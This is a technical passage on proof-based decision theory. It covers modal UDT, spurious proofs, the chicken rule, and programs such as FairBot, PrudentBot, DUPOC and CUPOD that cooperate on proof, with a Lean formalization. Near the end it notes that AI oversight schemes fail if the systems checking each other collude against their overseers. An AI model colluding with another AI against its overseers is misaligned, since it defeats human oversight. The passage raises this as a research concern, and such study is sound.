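Slepnev later restated the theory in provability logic, a simple formal language in which single letters stand for actions and outcomes, and □P means that Peano arithmetic proves P. Slepnev's slides, *Models of decision-making based on logical counterfactuals*, start with an offer of chocolate. Let A be the sentence "the agent says yes" and U the sentence "the agent gets chocolate". The agent says yes if and only if it can prove that saying yes leads to chocolate, so A is equivalent to □(A ⇒ U).

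If the offer is an ordinary one, U is equivalent to A, so A ⇒ A is trivially provable and the agent says yes. Now suppose only those who say no get chocolate, so U is equivalent to "not A". The agent says yes only if there is a proof of A ⇒ not A, which amounts to a proof that it says no. Peano arithmetic is sound, so no such proof exists, and the agent says no and gets its chocolate.

A appears in its own definition only inside □, so a theorem of provability logic guarantees that the definition has a solution that does not mention A. *From halting oracles to modal logic* explains how to turn a program with an oracle into such a definition. The agent's formula can mention the world, U, only inside □, because the agent can prove things about the world but cannot run it. The world's formula can mention A directly, because the world does run the agent. A computer can then solve the formulas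 to find what the agent does, although no computer could run the oracle.

For more than two outcomes, Slepnev's *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* gives a general rule, now known as modal UDT. The agent collects every provable statement of the form "this action leads to this outcome" and takes the action that goes with the best outcome. It is equivalent to go through the outcomes from best to worst, trying each action in turn, and stop at the first statement that is provable. If none is, the agent takes a default action. Soares and Fallenstein work through the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy in this way. With the payoffs used here, and with cooperating tried first, the agent asks up to three questions:

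1. Does S prove that cooperating pays 5? If so, cooperate.
2. Does S prove that defecting pays 5? If so, defect.
3. Does S prove that cooperating pays 3? If so, cooperate.

An agent cannot get 5 against an exact copy of itself. A proof that cooperating pays 5 would therefore amount to a proof that the agent does not cooperate, and the agent would respond by cooperating. Likewise, it would defect if it found a proof that it does not defect. The first two questions therefore have the same effect as the chicken rule, although the program does not explicitly include that rule. If S is sound, the answer to both questions is no. The answer to the third is yes, so the agent cooperates.

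When Slepnev's restatement appeared, one participant in the discussion noticed that it had dropped the chicken rule and could not remember why the rule had been needed. The 2011 agent needed it because that agent uses only one provable payoff per action, and without the rule that payoff could be spurious and too low. Modal UDT considers all the provable payoffs and acts on the highest. A spurious proof can then make an action look better but not worse, and if S is sound, the agent receives the payoff it acted on. *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* uses the same idea in a variant that looks for lower bounds on payoffs. S proves that cooperating with a copy pays at least 3, so the agent acts on a bound of 3 or more. It must then get at least 3, which is possible only if it cooperates.

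Modal UDT does not rule out all spurious proofs. Suppose the designer lists only the outcomes that can occur, 3 and 1. The agent first checks whether cooperating provably yields 3. It does, so the agent cooperates. S can verify this short computation, so it proves that the agent cooperates, and from that it proves that defecting would also have yielded 3. This theorem is spurious but harmless, because the agent already gets the best outcome on its list. The general rule, reached in the discussion of Slepnev's restatement, is that the agent either gets the best listed outcome or finds no spurious proofs.

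The protection covers only the agent's own actions, because the search can make a theorem about its own choice false by choosing differently, but it can't do this for another program's choice. Soares and Fallenstein give an example that uses the same search to find out what another program should do. That program chooses between High, Med and Low, worth 3, 2 and 1, and always picks Low. S proves that the program does not pick Med, and therefore that if it picks Med, the outcome is worth 3. If the search tries Med before High, it recommends Med.

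*Third-person counterfactuals* gives two conditions, each of which guarantees that modal UDT does as well as S can show to be possible. The first is that, for every action, S proves exactly one outcome and does not prove that the agent avoids the action. The second is that S proves some action leads to the best outcome on the list. The game against a copy meets the first condition if 5 is on the list, and the second if the list contains only 3 and 1. Other results compare modal UDT with every other agent that could have faced the same problem, provided the payoff provably depends only on the action. Peano arithmetic is sometimes too weak to find the best action in such problems. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* reports that adding a strong enough consistency axiom is sufficient, and that the result should hold with or without an explicit chicken rule.

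### What the proof assumes

The proof for the 2011 agent uses five assumptions about the game and about S.

- Both players run the same program with the same input, or programs that S can prove equivalent. A copy that merely checks its actions in a different order may not qualify.
- The players have the same payoffs. Slepnev called games with different payoffs "very difficult" and said that he had "no foothold at all" there.
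- S proves a payoff for every action. One reader suggested counting an unprovable payoff as 0 so that the agent could carry on. Slepnev agreed that this would work, but he did not want to call the result optimal.
- S can prove that the oracle answers consistently, but it cannot prove the negative answers on which the agent's choice depends.
- S is sound.

Slepnev at first assumed only that S was consistent, until a reader corrected him. An example shows why consistency is not enough. Take Peano arithmetic and add the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. The resulting system is consistent. Suppose that it also has a full description of the oracle, and that the agent checks cooperation first in step 1. The system falsely proves that it is inconsistent, and therefore that it proves everything, including A()≠C. From this it proves that the agent cooperates in step 1. But it has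 no actual proof of A()≠C, so the agent goes on to check defection. Because the system has proved that the agent cooperates, it also proves A()≠D, and the agent defects. Both copies do the same, and each gets 1 instead of 3.

### Whether the copy can take advantage

An agent and its exact copy cannot exploit each other, because one would have to defect while the other cooperates, and they always produce the same output. Soares and Fallenstein give this as the reason for cooperating, since either both players cooperate or both defect, and each gets more if both cooperate. The designer could not have done better with a different program, because any deterministic program that plays against itself without knowing which player it is gets either 3 or 1, and this agent gets 3.

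Causal decision theory (CDT) nevertheless recommends defecting. Neither player's action causes the other's, so CDT holds the copy's action fixed. If the copy cooperates with probability p, cooperating has an expected value of 3p and defecting has an expected value of 5p + (1 − p) = 4p + 1, which is higher for every p. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge that many decision theorists accept this conclusion even for perfect copies.

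The disagreement is about whether the agent may treat p as independent of what it does. A defender of CDT holds that the agent cannot influence the copy's action, and that if the copy is going to cooperate, defecting would yield 5. But the figure 4p + 1 gives weight to a case in which two runs of one program return different values, which the code of U and A rules out. Two copies that both follow CDT get 1 each. Someone who thinks only causal effects should count can accept all this and still call defecting rational, so the lemmas do not settle the philosophical question. They do show that an agent needs no special principle about copies to cooperate with one, because the match between the two players' actions is an ordinary theorem about the world program.

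Barasz, Christiano and colleagues designed programs that cooperate without being identical. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), they call an agent unexploitable if it never cooperates when its opponent defects. Slepnev's 2011 agent is unexploitable in this sense, even against opponents that are not copies, if S is sound. It cooperates only when it has proved a higher payoff for cooperating than for defecting. Defecting always gives at least 1, so the payoff for cooperating must be 3, which means the opponent is cooperating too.

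Modal UDT has no such guarantee, because it does not require a provable payoff for every action. If an opponent is certain to defect when the agent cooperates, but S cannot determine its response to defection, the only payoff S can prove is 0 for cooperating. Modal UDT therefore cooperates and gets 0. In the same game, the 2011 agent halts with an error and returns no action. Slepnev expected this to happen in many games between players that are not identical.

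## The Prisoner's Dilemma against a near copy

A very small difference between two proof-based agents can stop them from cooperating. In March 2013, a Less Wrong contributor writing as Karl described two versions of the 2011 agent that differ only in the order in which they go through the chicken rule. Each version cooperates with an exact copy of itself, but the two fail to cooperate with each other.

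Slepnev's definition of the agent did not specify the order in which it checks its actions. A reader of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* asked what the agent would return if S proved that it takes none of its actions. Another reader replied that it would return whichever action it checked first, and that the order does not matter because only an unsound S could prove this. Karl had also expected the order not to matter.

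### Two orders for the same check

The two programs begin like this:

```
def A():
    if S proves "A()≠D": return D
    if S proves "A()≠C": return C
    ...                                 # steps 2 and 3

def A'():
    if S proves "A'()≠C": return C
    if S proves "A'()≠D": return D
    ...                                 # steps 2 and 3
```

Steps 2 and 3, which compare provable payoffs and halt with an error if one is missing, are the same in both programs. If S is sound, the lines shown above never return anything. But S cannot prove its own soundness or even consistency, so it cannot rule out that these lines decide the game.

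### Models in which arithmetic is inconsistent

Karl's argument takes S to be Peano arithmetic and uses non-standard models. A model of Peano arithmetic is any collection of objects, with its own addition and multiplication, that satisfies all the axioms. The ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on form the standard model. Non-standard models contain all the ordinary numbers plus other objects, each larger than every ordinary number. These models satisfy the axioms too, so the axioms cannot rule out the extra objects.

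By Gödel's completeness theorem, Peano arithmetic proves a statement exactly when the statement is true in all of its models. Peano arithmetic does not prove its own consistency, so "Peano arithmetic is consistent" is false in at least one model.

Every proof has a code number, so "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" means that some number is the code of a proof of 0=1. No ordinary number is the code of such a proof, but in the strange model, one of the extra objects passes the arithmetical test for being one. Nobody could write out the corresponding "proof", because its length exceeds every ordinary number. It still counts as a proof within the model, and since anything follows from a contradiction, every statement counts as provable there.

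Programs also behave differently in such a model. Arithmetic describes a program's run as a list of its successive states, and a model with extra numbers can include runs with more steps than any ordinary number. A search for a proof of 0=1 never stops in reality, but in this model it stops after such a run. An oracle that follows the model therefore answers yes whenever the agent asks whether S proves something.

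### How the game breaks down

Let M be a model of this kind. In M, the first check in each program succeeds. A finds that S "proves" A()≠D and so it defects, while A' finds that S "proves" A'()≠C and so it cooperates. A gets 5 and A' gets 0. When a version plays its exact copy, both players make the same move even in M:

| Players | Moves in M | Payoffs in M | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and A | defect, defect | 1, 1 | both cooperate |
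| A' and A' | cooperate, cooperate | 3, 3 | both cooperate |
| A and A' | defect, cooperate | 5, 0 | both halt with an error |

Any theorem of S must also be true in M, so M limits what the agents can prove. Let U be the program that computes A's payoff, and let U' be the program that computes the payoff of A'.

1. In M, A defects and gets 5. "A()=D ⇒ U()=1" is therefore false in M, and S cannot prove it. The only payoff that S could prove for A's defecting is 5.
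2. In M, A' cooperates and gets 0. The only payoff that S could prove for the cooperation of A' is therefore 0.
3. Suppose that A finds a payoff for both of its actions. The payoff for defecting is then 5, the highest in the game, so A defects. Since S is sound, A really does get 5, which means that A' cooperates.
4. But A' cooperates only if it has found a higher payoff for cooperating than for defecting. The payoff for cooperating could only be 0, and defecting pays at least 1. So A' does not cooperate.
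5. This contradicts step 3. So A does not find a payoff for both actions, and it halts with an error.

A' also halts without taking an action. It would act only if S had proved the action's payoff. But U' returns no payoff when A returns no move, so any such theorem would be false.

Karl stated the obstacle in general form. Let a be the action an agent of this design checks first, and let u₀ be the payoff U returns in M. The agent takes a in M, so S cannot prove any payoff for a except u₀. The same argument applies to every model in which S is inconsistent. If two such models give different payoffs, S proves no payoff for a, and the agent halts.

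The restriction does no harm in Newcomb's problem. If the agent checks action 1 first, it takes only the large box in M, the prediction matches, and U correctly returns 1,000,000. The restriction causes trouble when the world contains another program that consults the oracle, because that program also behaves strangely in M. Nisan's two players, who receive slightly different inputs, avoid this because whenever the chicken rule applies to one of them, it applies to the other with the same result.

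Benson-Tilsen proved that the chicken rule guarantees the best action for a simple class of agents. Karl's example does not contradict this, because the proof assumes that S can establish what each action leads to, and A and A' cannot do this when they face each other.

### Two attempted repairs

In the discussion that followed, Dai suggested two ways around the problem. The first dropped the chicken rule and gave the agent a stronger oracle. An ordinary program prints its answer and stops, but a "general Turing machine" may keep revising its answer forever, and its output is whatever answer it eventually settles on. Dai's oracle would report that final answer. The agent could then consider all theorems of the form "A()=a ⇒ U()≥u" and take the action with the highest u, returning an error if there was no highest u. Dai liked this design because it needed no arbitrary limit on proofs and could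 handle infinitely many actions.

Karl replied that such an agent always returns an error. Suppose S proves that it does. Then S proves that the agent takes no action, and so "A()=a ⇒ U()≥u" is provable for every action and every u, however large. No u is the highest, and the agent returns an error. S can follow this reasoning, so S proves "if it is provable that the agent returns an error, then it does". By Löb's theorem, S proves that the agent returns an error. (Modal UDT escapes this trap because it works through a finite list of outcomes. If S proved that it took no action, the agent would find a proof for the best outcome on the list and act on it.)

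Dai accepted this and said he didn't know how to fix the design without something equivalent to the chicken rule. He then asked why the rule has to consider the actions one at a time. An agent could instead go through all the theorems of Peano arithmetic in some order and return a as soon as it found a theorem of the form A()≠a, for any a. The agent would then not need to put its actions in a fixed order, although two agents might still list the theorems differently.

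In Karl's view, the result depends on how different the two lists are. The players can cooperate if Peano arithmetic proves that, if there are theorems of this kind about both players, the first one on each list names the same action. Otherwise there is a model in which the players make different moves, and the original problem returns. Karl doubted that any redesign would avoid it altogether. There is always a model in which every statement counts as provable, and the agent's behaviour always depends on what happens in that model, because Peano arithmetic proves nothing that is false in it.

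Two designers could agree to have their programs check actions in alphabetical order, which would fix the problem for this pair. But they would have to agree beforehand, and two programs might differ in many other details.

### A theory for one player

Slepnev conceded the point and said he had meant to claim only that the proof works for identical players. He doubted that an agent should cooperate with a copy of itself that has an innocent-looking modification if it cannot prove that the copy will not take advantage of it. For different agents to cooperate, someone has to decide how different they may be. One could define whole families of agents whose members all cooperate with each other, but Slepnev thought this would miss the main difficulty. UDT is fundamentally a single-player theory, in which the agent looks for perfect logical correlates of itself in the world, and he suspected that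 games with several players need a big new insight.

On this view, the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy is really a single-player problem, because one program's output determines both moves. Slepnev had already called the case of identical players trivial for an agent with an oracle, and the case of different programs moderately difficult. The known solutions for different programs favoured one outcome from the start.

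The hope that players will cooperate merely because they think alike is older than proof-based agents. Hofstadter (1985), who used the same payoffs in dollars, observed that two people who reason alike will both talk themselves into defecting. A and A' also reason alike by any ordinary standard, but that is not enough for a proof-based agent, which needs a theorem connecting the other player's move with its own.

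Slepnev later described more exactly where UDT applies in *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium*. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. If all players have the same utility function, everyone using UDT is a Nash equilibrium and gives them all the highest expected utility they can get. In such games, a player can adopt UDT without assuming that the others have done so. The Prisoner's Dilemma falls outside this result because the two players value the same outcome differently.

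Demski developed the objection further in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*. A UDT agent chooses its policy before it takes any information into account, and in this sense it tries to move first. That helps against an opponent who only responds to it. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve. A driver known to be committed to going straight forces a responsive opponent to swerve. But two UDT agents cannot both move first. Demski describes them as racing to make the least informed decision, and compares them to two people who must coordinate by writing down their choices at the same time without looking at each other's paper.

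The underlying problem is how players come to expect the same equilibrium when a game has several. In most explanations, they learn what to expect by playing repeatedly, in fact or in imagination. Repetition makes cooperation possible, but it also creates many other equilibria, some of them very bad for everyone. Demski concludes that reasoning about other players requires some form of learning, which UDT is meant to postpone until after it chooses a policy. He says this is an intuition and far from a proof. He still thinks UDT is right about a good deal, including how to treat uncertainty about ordinary facts.

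One reader proposed in reply the variant of UDT that acts on provable lower bounds, which cooperates with its copy in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Chicken, it swerves unless it can prove that its opponent will swerve, so it swerves against itself, although S cannot prove this. Another reader said he would drive straight at such an agent and expect it to foresee this and swerve, even if it had far more computing power than he did.

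Other commenters doubted that any theory could be best in every game with several players, because the best strategy depends on whom one meets if players aim for different equilibria. Demski thought this framing assumed too much, since the idea of an equilibrium already requires that the players somehow know which one they are in. The objection to UDT therefore leaves open whether a rival theory handles near copies better, but it does show that the success with exact copies cannot be extended by treating a sufficiently similar program as identical.

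### Odd counterfactuals

The strange models also appear in single-player problems. One participant in the discussion of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* at first thought the chicken rule might have solved a long-standing problem about counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened otherwise. The rule ensures that S never refutes any of the agent's actions, so S contains a consistent theory of what follows from each one. The participant soon found the construction less interesting, and Fallenstein then gave an example in which the theory for one action is consistent but still leads the agent to choose badly.

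An agent chooses between two actions. Action 2 always pays 5. Action 1 pays 10, unless S proves that the agent does not take action 1, in which case it pays 0:

```
def U():
    if A() == 2: return 5
    if S proves "A()≠1": return 0
    return 10
```

S is sound, so an agent that takes action 1 can never meet the condition for getting 0. A program that returns 1 without any reasoning gets 10. Modal UDT tries the best payoffs first and, for each payoff, checks action 1 before action 2. It takes action 2 and gets 5.

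Let K be the statement "if A()=1, then S proves A()≠1".

1. Suppose that S proves K. By the code of U, action 1 pays 0 whenever S proves A()≠1. So S proves "A()=1 ⇒ U()=0".
2. Suppose also that the agent takes action 1. S proves "A()=2 ⇒ U()=5" directly from the code, so the search never goes below a payoff of 5. The agent must therefore have found that S proves "A()=1 ⇒ U()=10" or "A()=1 ⇒ U()=5".
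3. Both of these conflict with "A()=1 ⇒ U()=0". S can combine the conflicting theorems into a proof of A()≠1, which is what K requires.
4. So if K is provable, K is true. S can carry out this reasoning, and by Löb's theorem S proves K.

The agent therefore takes action 2. If it took action 1, then by K there would be a proof that it does not, and S would have proved a falsehood. It also follows that S proves "A()=1 ⇒ U()=0", so the agent's method assigns a payoff of 0 to the action that would have yielded 10.

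Unlike the spurious theorem in the five-and-ten problem, this one does not come with a proof that the agent avoids the action. If S proved A()≠1, it would also prove "A()=1 ⇒ U()=10", and the agent would take action 1 at the first question.

The theorem comes from the same models that separate A from A'. The real agent takes action 2, so it takes action 1 only in non-standard models. In each of those models, S "proves" that the agent does not take action 1. S then also "proves" that action 1 pays 10, which means that the agent's first question gets the answer yes, and so S "proves" that the agent takes action 1. S is therefore inconsistent in these models. The agent's method is meant to find what would happen if it took action 1, but it finds only what happens in these models. The chicken rule, or the part of the search that does the same job, guarantees that there is some model for every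 action, but not that the model resembles the real world in the respects that affect the payoff.

Fallenstein considered several reasons not to worry. For any agent, one can design a problem on which it does badly. One could also call this problem unfair, because the payoff depends on what S can prove about the agent as well as on what the agent does. The proof also works only when the agent and the world program use the same system. An agent with a stronger system than Peano arithmetic escapes this problem, although one can construct a matching problem for the stronger system.

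Fallenstein thought the example still mattered because the agent gets no warning. In a problem that rewards action 1 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and action 2 if it is not, modal UDT based on Peano arithmetic cannot prove a payoff for either action, so it falls back on its default and may choose wrongly. But the missing proofs at least show that its method does not apply. In Fallenstein's example, S proves exactly one payoff for each action and refutes neither action. This meets a condition given in *Third-person counterfactuals* under which modal UDT does as well as S can show to be possible. By that standard, taking 5 is optimal.

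Benson-Tilsen notes a related difficulty for agents that use probabilities. In one framework for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, the probabilistic chicken rule may only raise the probability of an action the agent will not take from zero to an infinitesimal. The agent could then calculate what to expect from the action, but it would rely on possibilities it considers almost impossible.

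Fallenstein also used her example against a conjecture about which conditionals an agent may trust. Under the conjecture, "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0" would be a good counterfactual, because S proves it and does not prove that action 1 pays 10. But if we replace the agent with a program that just takes action 1, the payoff is 10.

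## Programs that cooperate on proof of cooperation

Two proof-based agents that differ only in the order of their checks fail to cooperate because neither can prove how the other's move is related to its own. Programs in another family search for a proof of a simpler statement, that the opponent cooperates, and cooperate if they find one. They never compare payoffs, and they can cooperate with opponents whose code looks quite different from theirs.

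The players are now separate programs rather than parts of one world program. Each receives the other's source code as input and returns C (cooperate) or D (defect). X(Y) is the action that program X returns when given Y's source code. The payoffs are unchanged.

Moshe Tennenholtz (2004) called a pair of programs a "program equilibrium" if neither designer could get a higher payoff by submitting a different program while the other's stayed the same. Such a pair is a Nash equilibrium of the game between the designers. Two programs that always defect form a program equilibrium, but so do some pairs that cooperate.

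### Cooperating only with identical code

The oldest example compares two texts. Preston McAfee (1984) and J. V. Howard (1988) each described a program that cooperates only if the opponent's source code is identical to its own, and Tennenholtz later used the same idea. Barasz and colleagues call it CliqueBot:

```
def CliqueBot(X):
    if the code of X is the same text as my own: return C
    return D
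```

Two CliqueBots get 3 each. If one designer submits any other program, CliqueBot defects against it and that designer gets at most 1, so the pair is a program equilibrium. CliqueBot also never cooperates with a defector, because it cooperates only with its exact copy.

If a program cooperates only with exact copies of itself, a trivial edit to one copy stops the cooperation. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) describes adding a comment to one of the two programs, which the computer ignores when it runs the code. The texts no longer match, so both programs defect and each gets 1. The same happens if one designer writes in C++ and the other in Python. A designer could give the program a list of acceptable opponents, but Barasz and colleagues object that the designer would then have to do all the reasoning about who is worth cooperating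 with.

If both programs instead choose by simulating each other, each simulation starts another and neither program ever returns an action.

### FairBot

Barasz and colleagues replace the comparison of texts with a proof search. Here S is Peano arithmetic, and for now proofs can be of any length:

```
def FairBot(X):
    if S proves "X(FairBot)=C": return C
    return D
```

If S is sound, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it, because S would have to have proved a falsehood. The outcome when FairBot plays against itself is harder to see. Each copy's cooperation seems to depend on the other's, and mutual defection would be consistent with the code if neither search found a proof.

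Two copies of FairBot cooperate, as Slepnev first showed in an unpublished draft. Let P be "FairBot(FairBot)=C". If the proof system S proves P, then FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, which makes P true. S can prove this implication from FairBot's code, so by Löb's theorem S proves P.

This short proof assumes that both players are the same program, so it does not show that FairBot can cooperate with a near copy. To show that, Barasz and colleagues consider two separate versions, FairBot₁ and FairBot₂. Let P be "FairBot₁ cooperates with FairBot₂" and Q be "FairBot₂ cooperates with FairBot₁".

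1. FairBot₂ cooperates if S proves P, and FairBot₁ cooperates if S proves Q. S can read this off the code, so it proves "if P is provable, then Q" and "if Q is provable, then P".
2. Suppose that S proves "P and Q". Then it proves P and it proves Q.
3. By step 1, Q and P are then both true.
4. S can carry out steps 2 and 3, so it proves "if 'P and Q' is provable, then P and Q".
5. By Löb's theorem, S proves "P and Q", and both programs cooperate.

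This argument doesn't assume that the two programs have the same text or use a theorem that they make the same move, so adding a comment to one program doesn't affect it. The two FairBots also cooperate in the non-standard models that separated the two versions of the 2011 agent, because every search succeeds in those models and a successful search always makes a FairBot cooperate.

The two programs will cooperate even if they use different formal systems, as long as both systems include the theorems of some common system for which Löb's argument works, and the common system can prove this. For example, one FairBot could use Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and the other could use Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. They would still cooperate, although their axioms contradict each other.

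### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that ignores its input and always cooperates. FairBot gets 3, when it could have had 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues count this as a fault, though some readers may think it a virtue. They give a deliberately silly example in which someone with a cold is deciding whether to go out and infect their friends. The virus could mutate and put its host in hospital, where it might start an outbreak, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus always cooperates, but nobody would infect their friends in return.

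PrudentBot adds a second condition. It cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects:

```
def PrudentBot(X):
    if S proves "X(PrudentBot)=C"
       and S+1 proves "X(DefectBot)=D": return C
    return D
```

S+1 is S with the extra axiom that S is consistent. PrudentBot needs this stronger system to prove that other proof-searching programs defect against DefectBot. FairBot, for example, defects against DefectBot because S has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. S cannot prove that it lacks such a proof, but S+1 can, so S+1 proves "FairBot(DefectBot)=D". It also proves "PrudentBot(DefectBot)=D".

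When PrudentBot meets FairBot or another PrudentBot, the second condition therefore holds. What remains is FairBot's condition, and the argument for two FairBots shows that both players cooperate. CooperateBot fails the second condition because it cooperates with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects and gets 5. DefectBot fails the first condition. The table gives the row program's move first:

| | Exact copy | Copy with an added comment | FairBot | CooperateBot | DefectBot |
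|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CliqueBot** | C, C | D, D | D, D | D, C | D, D |
| **FairBot** | C, C | C, C | C, C | C, C | D, D |
| **PrudentBot** | C, C | C, C | C, C | D, C | D, D |

Barasz and colleagues prove that programs of this type need some such test against a third program. Suppose that a program decides using only what S can prove about the opponent's move against that program. If S proves that the program cooperates with FairBot, then S also proves that FairBot cooperates in return. The program then cannot distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot, since S proves that both cooperate with it, so it must cooperate with CooperateBot too.

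### Unexploitable but not optimal

CliqueBot, FairBot and PrudentBot are unexploitable, meaning that they never cooperate with a program that defects against them. For FairBot and PrudentBot, this assumes that the formal systems they use are sound. DefectBot is unexploitable too, so the property guarantees a payoff of at least 1 but not the highest payoff the program could get.

No program can do best against every opponent, since someone can always write an opponent that treats it worse than other programs. Barasz and colleagues therefore look for optimality within a narrower class, the "modal agents". A modal agent's move depends only on what certain formal systems can prove about the opponent's moves against the agent itself and against a fixed list of simpler modal agents. FairBot and PrudentBot belong to this class, but CliqueBot does not, because it distinguishes between programs that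 behave identically. As with modal UDT, a computer can work out what any two modal agents do against each other.

Three obstacles remain even within this class.

- If two modal agents ever behave differently towards some modal agent, there is another modal agent that cooperates with one of them and defects against the other. One such opponent, TrollBot, cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, so it punishes good sense.
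- JustBot cooperates with X if S proves that X cooperates with FairBot. Every modal agent treats JustBot exactly as it treats FairBot, so none can exploit it. But a program that cooperates with FairBot's exact text and with nothing else gets 5 from JustBot.
- Some opponents cooperate only on the basis of proofs in a very strong system. Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot misses out on cooperation with all sufficiently demanding opponents of this kind. (The paper gives only an outline of the proof of this last claim.)

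*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* does not prove that PrudentBot is optimal, and it leaves open whether any useful definition of optimality exists. It argues informally that PrudentBot is good enough for the opponents it is likely to meet, because people are unlikely to build a TrollBot except to make a point.

### Proofs of limited length

A real program has to stop searching at some point, so let FairBotₖ be the version that looks only at proofs of at most k characters. If k is tiny, it finds no proofs and always defects. If k is enormous, say 10^100, two copies cooperate. Critch reports that he asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists about this case, and all of them either predicted that both copies would search to the limit without finding a proof or predicted cooperation for an invalid reason.

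He proved that they cooperate for every sufficiently large k. The proof uses a version of Löb's theorem for bounded proofs. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, such as "FairBotₖ cooperates with its copy". Suppose S proves that, for every k, if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true. If f grows fast enough, there is some threshold beyond which S proves p(k) for every k. The theorem rests on several assumptions about S:

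- S can describe every computable function.
- S can write the number k in about log k symbols, as ordinary decimal or binary notation does. Writing k as a row of k strokes would take too much space.
- S allows abbreviations, so that a proof does not have to repeat long expressions.
- If a statement has a proof of n characters, S can verify this fact in a proof of at most E(n) characters, and f(k) must eventually exceed E applied to any multiple of log k. Critch expects E(n) to be roughly proportional to n in practical systems, in which case f only has to grow faster than log k.

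The proof follows the usual proof of Löb's theorem but also tracks the length of proofs in characters. It uses a self-referential statement L(k), equivalent to "if L(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)", where g grows faster than log k but much more slowly than f. For large k, if L(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k) has a proof within f(k) characters, and so p(k) is true by hypothesis. L(k) is therefore true for every large k. S can prove this for all large k in a single proof, whose length does not depend on k. Applying that proof to a particular k adds only about log k characters, to write k. For large k, the resulting proof of L(k) is within g(k) characters, and p(k) follows. The argument does not require writing out the apparent regress, in which each program depends on a proof about a proof about a proof.

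For FairBotₖ, f(k) is k, which is more than enough. Critch extends the result to any two programs, even with different limits, that each cooperate whenever they find a proof that the other cooperates, as long as each searches sufficiently further when its opponent's source code is long.

The order of the search does not affect FairBot's decision, although it matters a great deal for agents that compare payoffs. FairBot needs any proof of one particular statement. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) suggest in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* that a designer can put the proof of mutual cooperation first, so that both programs stop almost at once.

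### "Unless proof" in two directions

Critch and colleagues rename the bounded FairBot DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation", and compare it with its mirror image, CUPOD, which cooperates unless it finds a proof of defection:

```
def DUPOC(X):
    if S proves "X(DUPOC)=C" in at most k characters: return C
    return D

def CUPOD(X):
    if S proves "X(CUPOD)=D" in at most k characters: return D
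    return C
```

CUPOD seems nicer than DUPOC because it defects only after proving that its opponent defects. If S is sound, CUPOD never takes advantage of an opponent, and DUPOC never lets an opponent take advantage of it. One might expect two copies of CUPOD to cooperate and two copies of DUPOC to defect.

For large k, exact copies of CUPOD ("Cooperate Unless Proof Of Defection") defect against each other and get 1 each, while exact copies of DUPOC ("Defect Unless Proof Of Cooperation") cooperate and get 3 each. Let p(k) be the statement "CUPOD defects against its copy". If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters in the proof system S, CUPOD finds it and defects, so p(k) is true. This implication can be proved in S from CUPOD's code, and the bounded version of Löb's theorem then gives a proof of p(k) that both copies find, so both defect. The same argument, with cooperation and defection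 swapped, shows that copies of DUPOC cooperate.

A self-fulfilling proof can lead only to the action for which the program requires a proof. DUPOC requires a proof to cooperate, and CUPOD requires a proof to defect. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science students and staff what copies of DUPOC would do against each other, around 95% guessed that they would defect.

More reasoning power leads to a worse outcome when CUPOD faces a copy of itself. If proofs are limited to ten characters, no relevant proof fits, so the two copies cooperate, though each would also cooperate with DefectBot and get nothing. The copies defect only when they can reason about each other in detail. Critch and colleagues suggest that some human institutions may also cooperate only because they understand each other poorly, and that two such institutions should adopt a policy closer to DUPOC's before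 they become more transparent.

Critch and colleagues also describe a program that cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". This program is closer to the proof-based agents of the earlier sections, which also try to prove conditionals about their own actions. It cooperates with its copy and with DUPOC, and no opponent can exploit it. As with modal UDT, a proof that it does not cooperate would make it cooperate.

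Its mirror image defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) shows that for large k this program defects against everyone, including CooperateBot. This corrects Critch and colleagues, who stated that it cooperates with CooperateBot. If the program finds a proof of the conditional, it defects, which makes "I cooperate" false and the conditional true whatever the opponent does. By Löb's theorem, the proof therefore exists for large k. It is the same kind of spurious proof as in the five-and-ten problem.

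### Checking the results by machine

Mistakes of this kind are a good reason to have a computer check the proofs. Duclaux and colleagues did this in Lean, a programming language whose core program verifies each step of a proof. They wanted to give the theory firm foundations and to learn how cooperation depends on what programs know about each other. Their practical concern is collusion. Some AI safety proposals rely on one system to check or challenge another. These proposals fail if the systems cooperate against their overseers, so mutual cooperation is the outcome to avoid in these models.

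Duclaux and colleagues use Peano arithmetic with two extra symbols for the actions C and D. An axiom sets one symbol equal to 0 and the other to 1, without specifying which. The Lean version has about 159,000 lines, most of them written by AI models. About 96,000 of those lines deal with one assumption behind the bounded Löb theorem, a limit on the length of the proof S needs to verify one of its own proofs. Critch and colleagues had assumed that this length grows in proportion to the length of the original proof. Duclaux and colleagues prove a weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16, which is still sufficient.

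The main theorem settles what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD with the same limit. Critch and colleagues had guessed that DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates. They saw that symmetry ought to prove it, but the argument had a gap, because exchanging C and D in the two programs does not exchange them inside the proof checker. The new formal system treats the two symbols alike, which closes the gap:

1. Exchange C and D throughout any valid proof. The result is another valid proof of the same length.
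2. CUPOD is DUPOC with C and D exchanged, so each program's search succeeds exactly when the other's does.
3. The two programs therefore make opposite moves.
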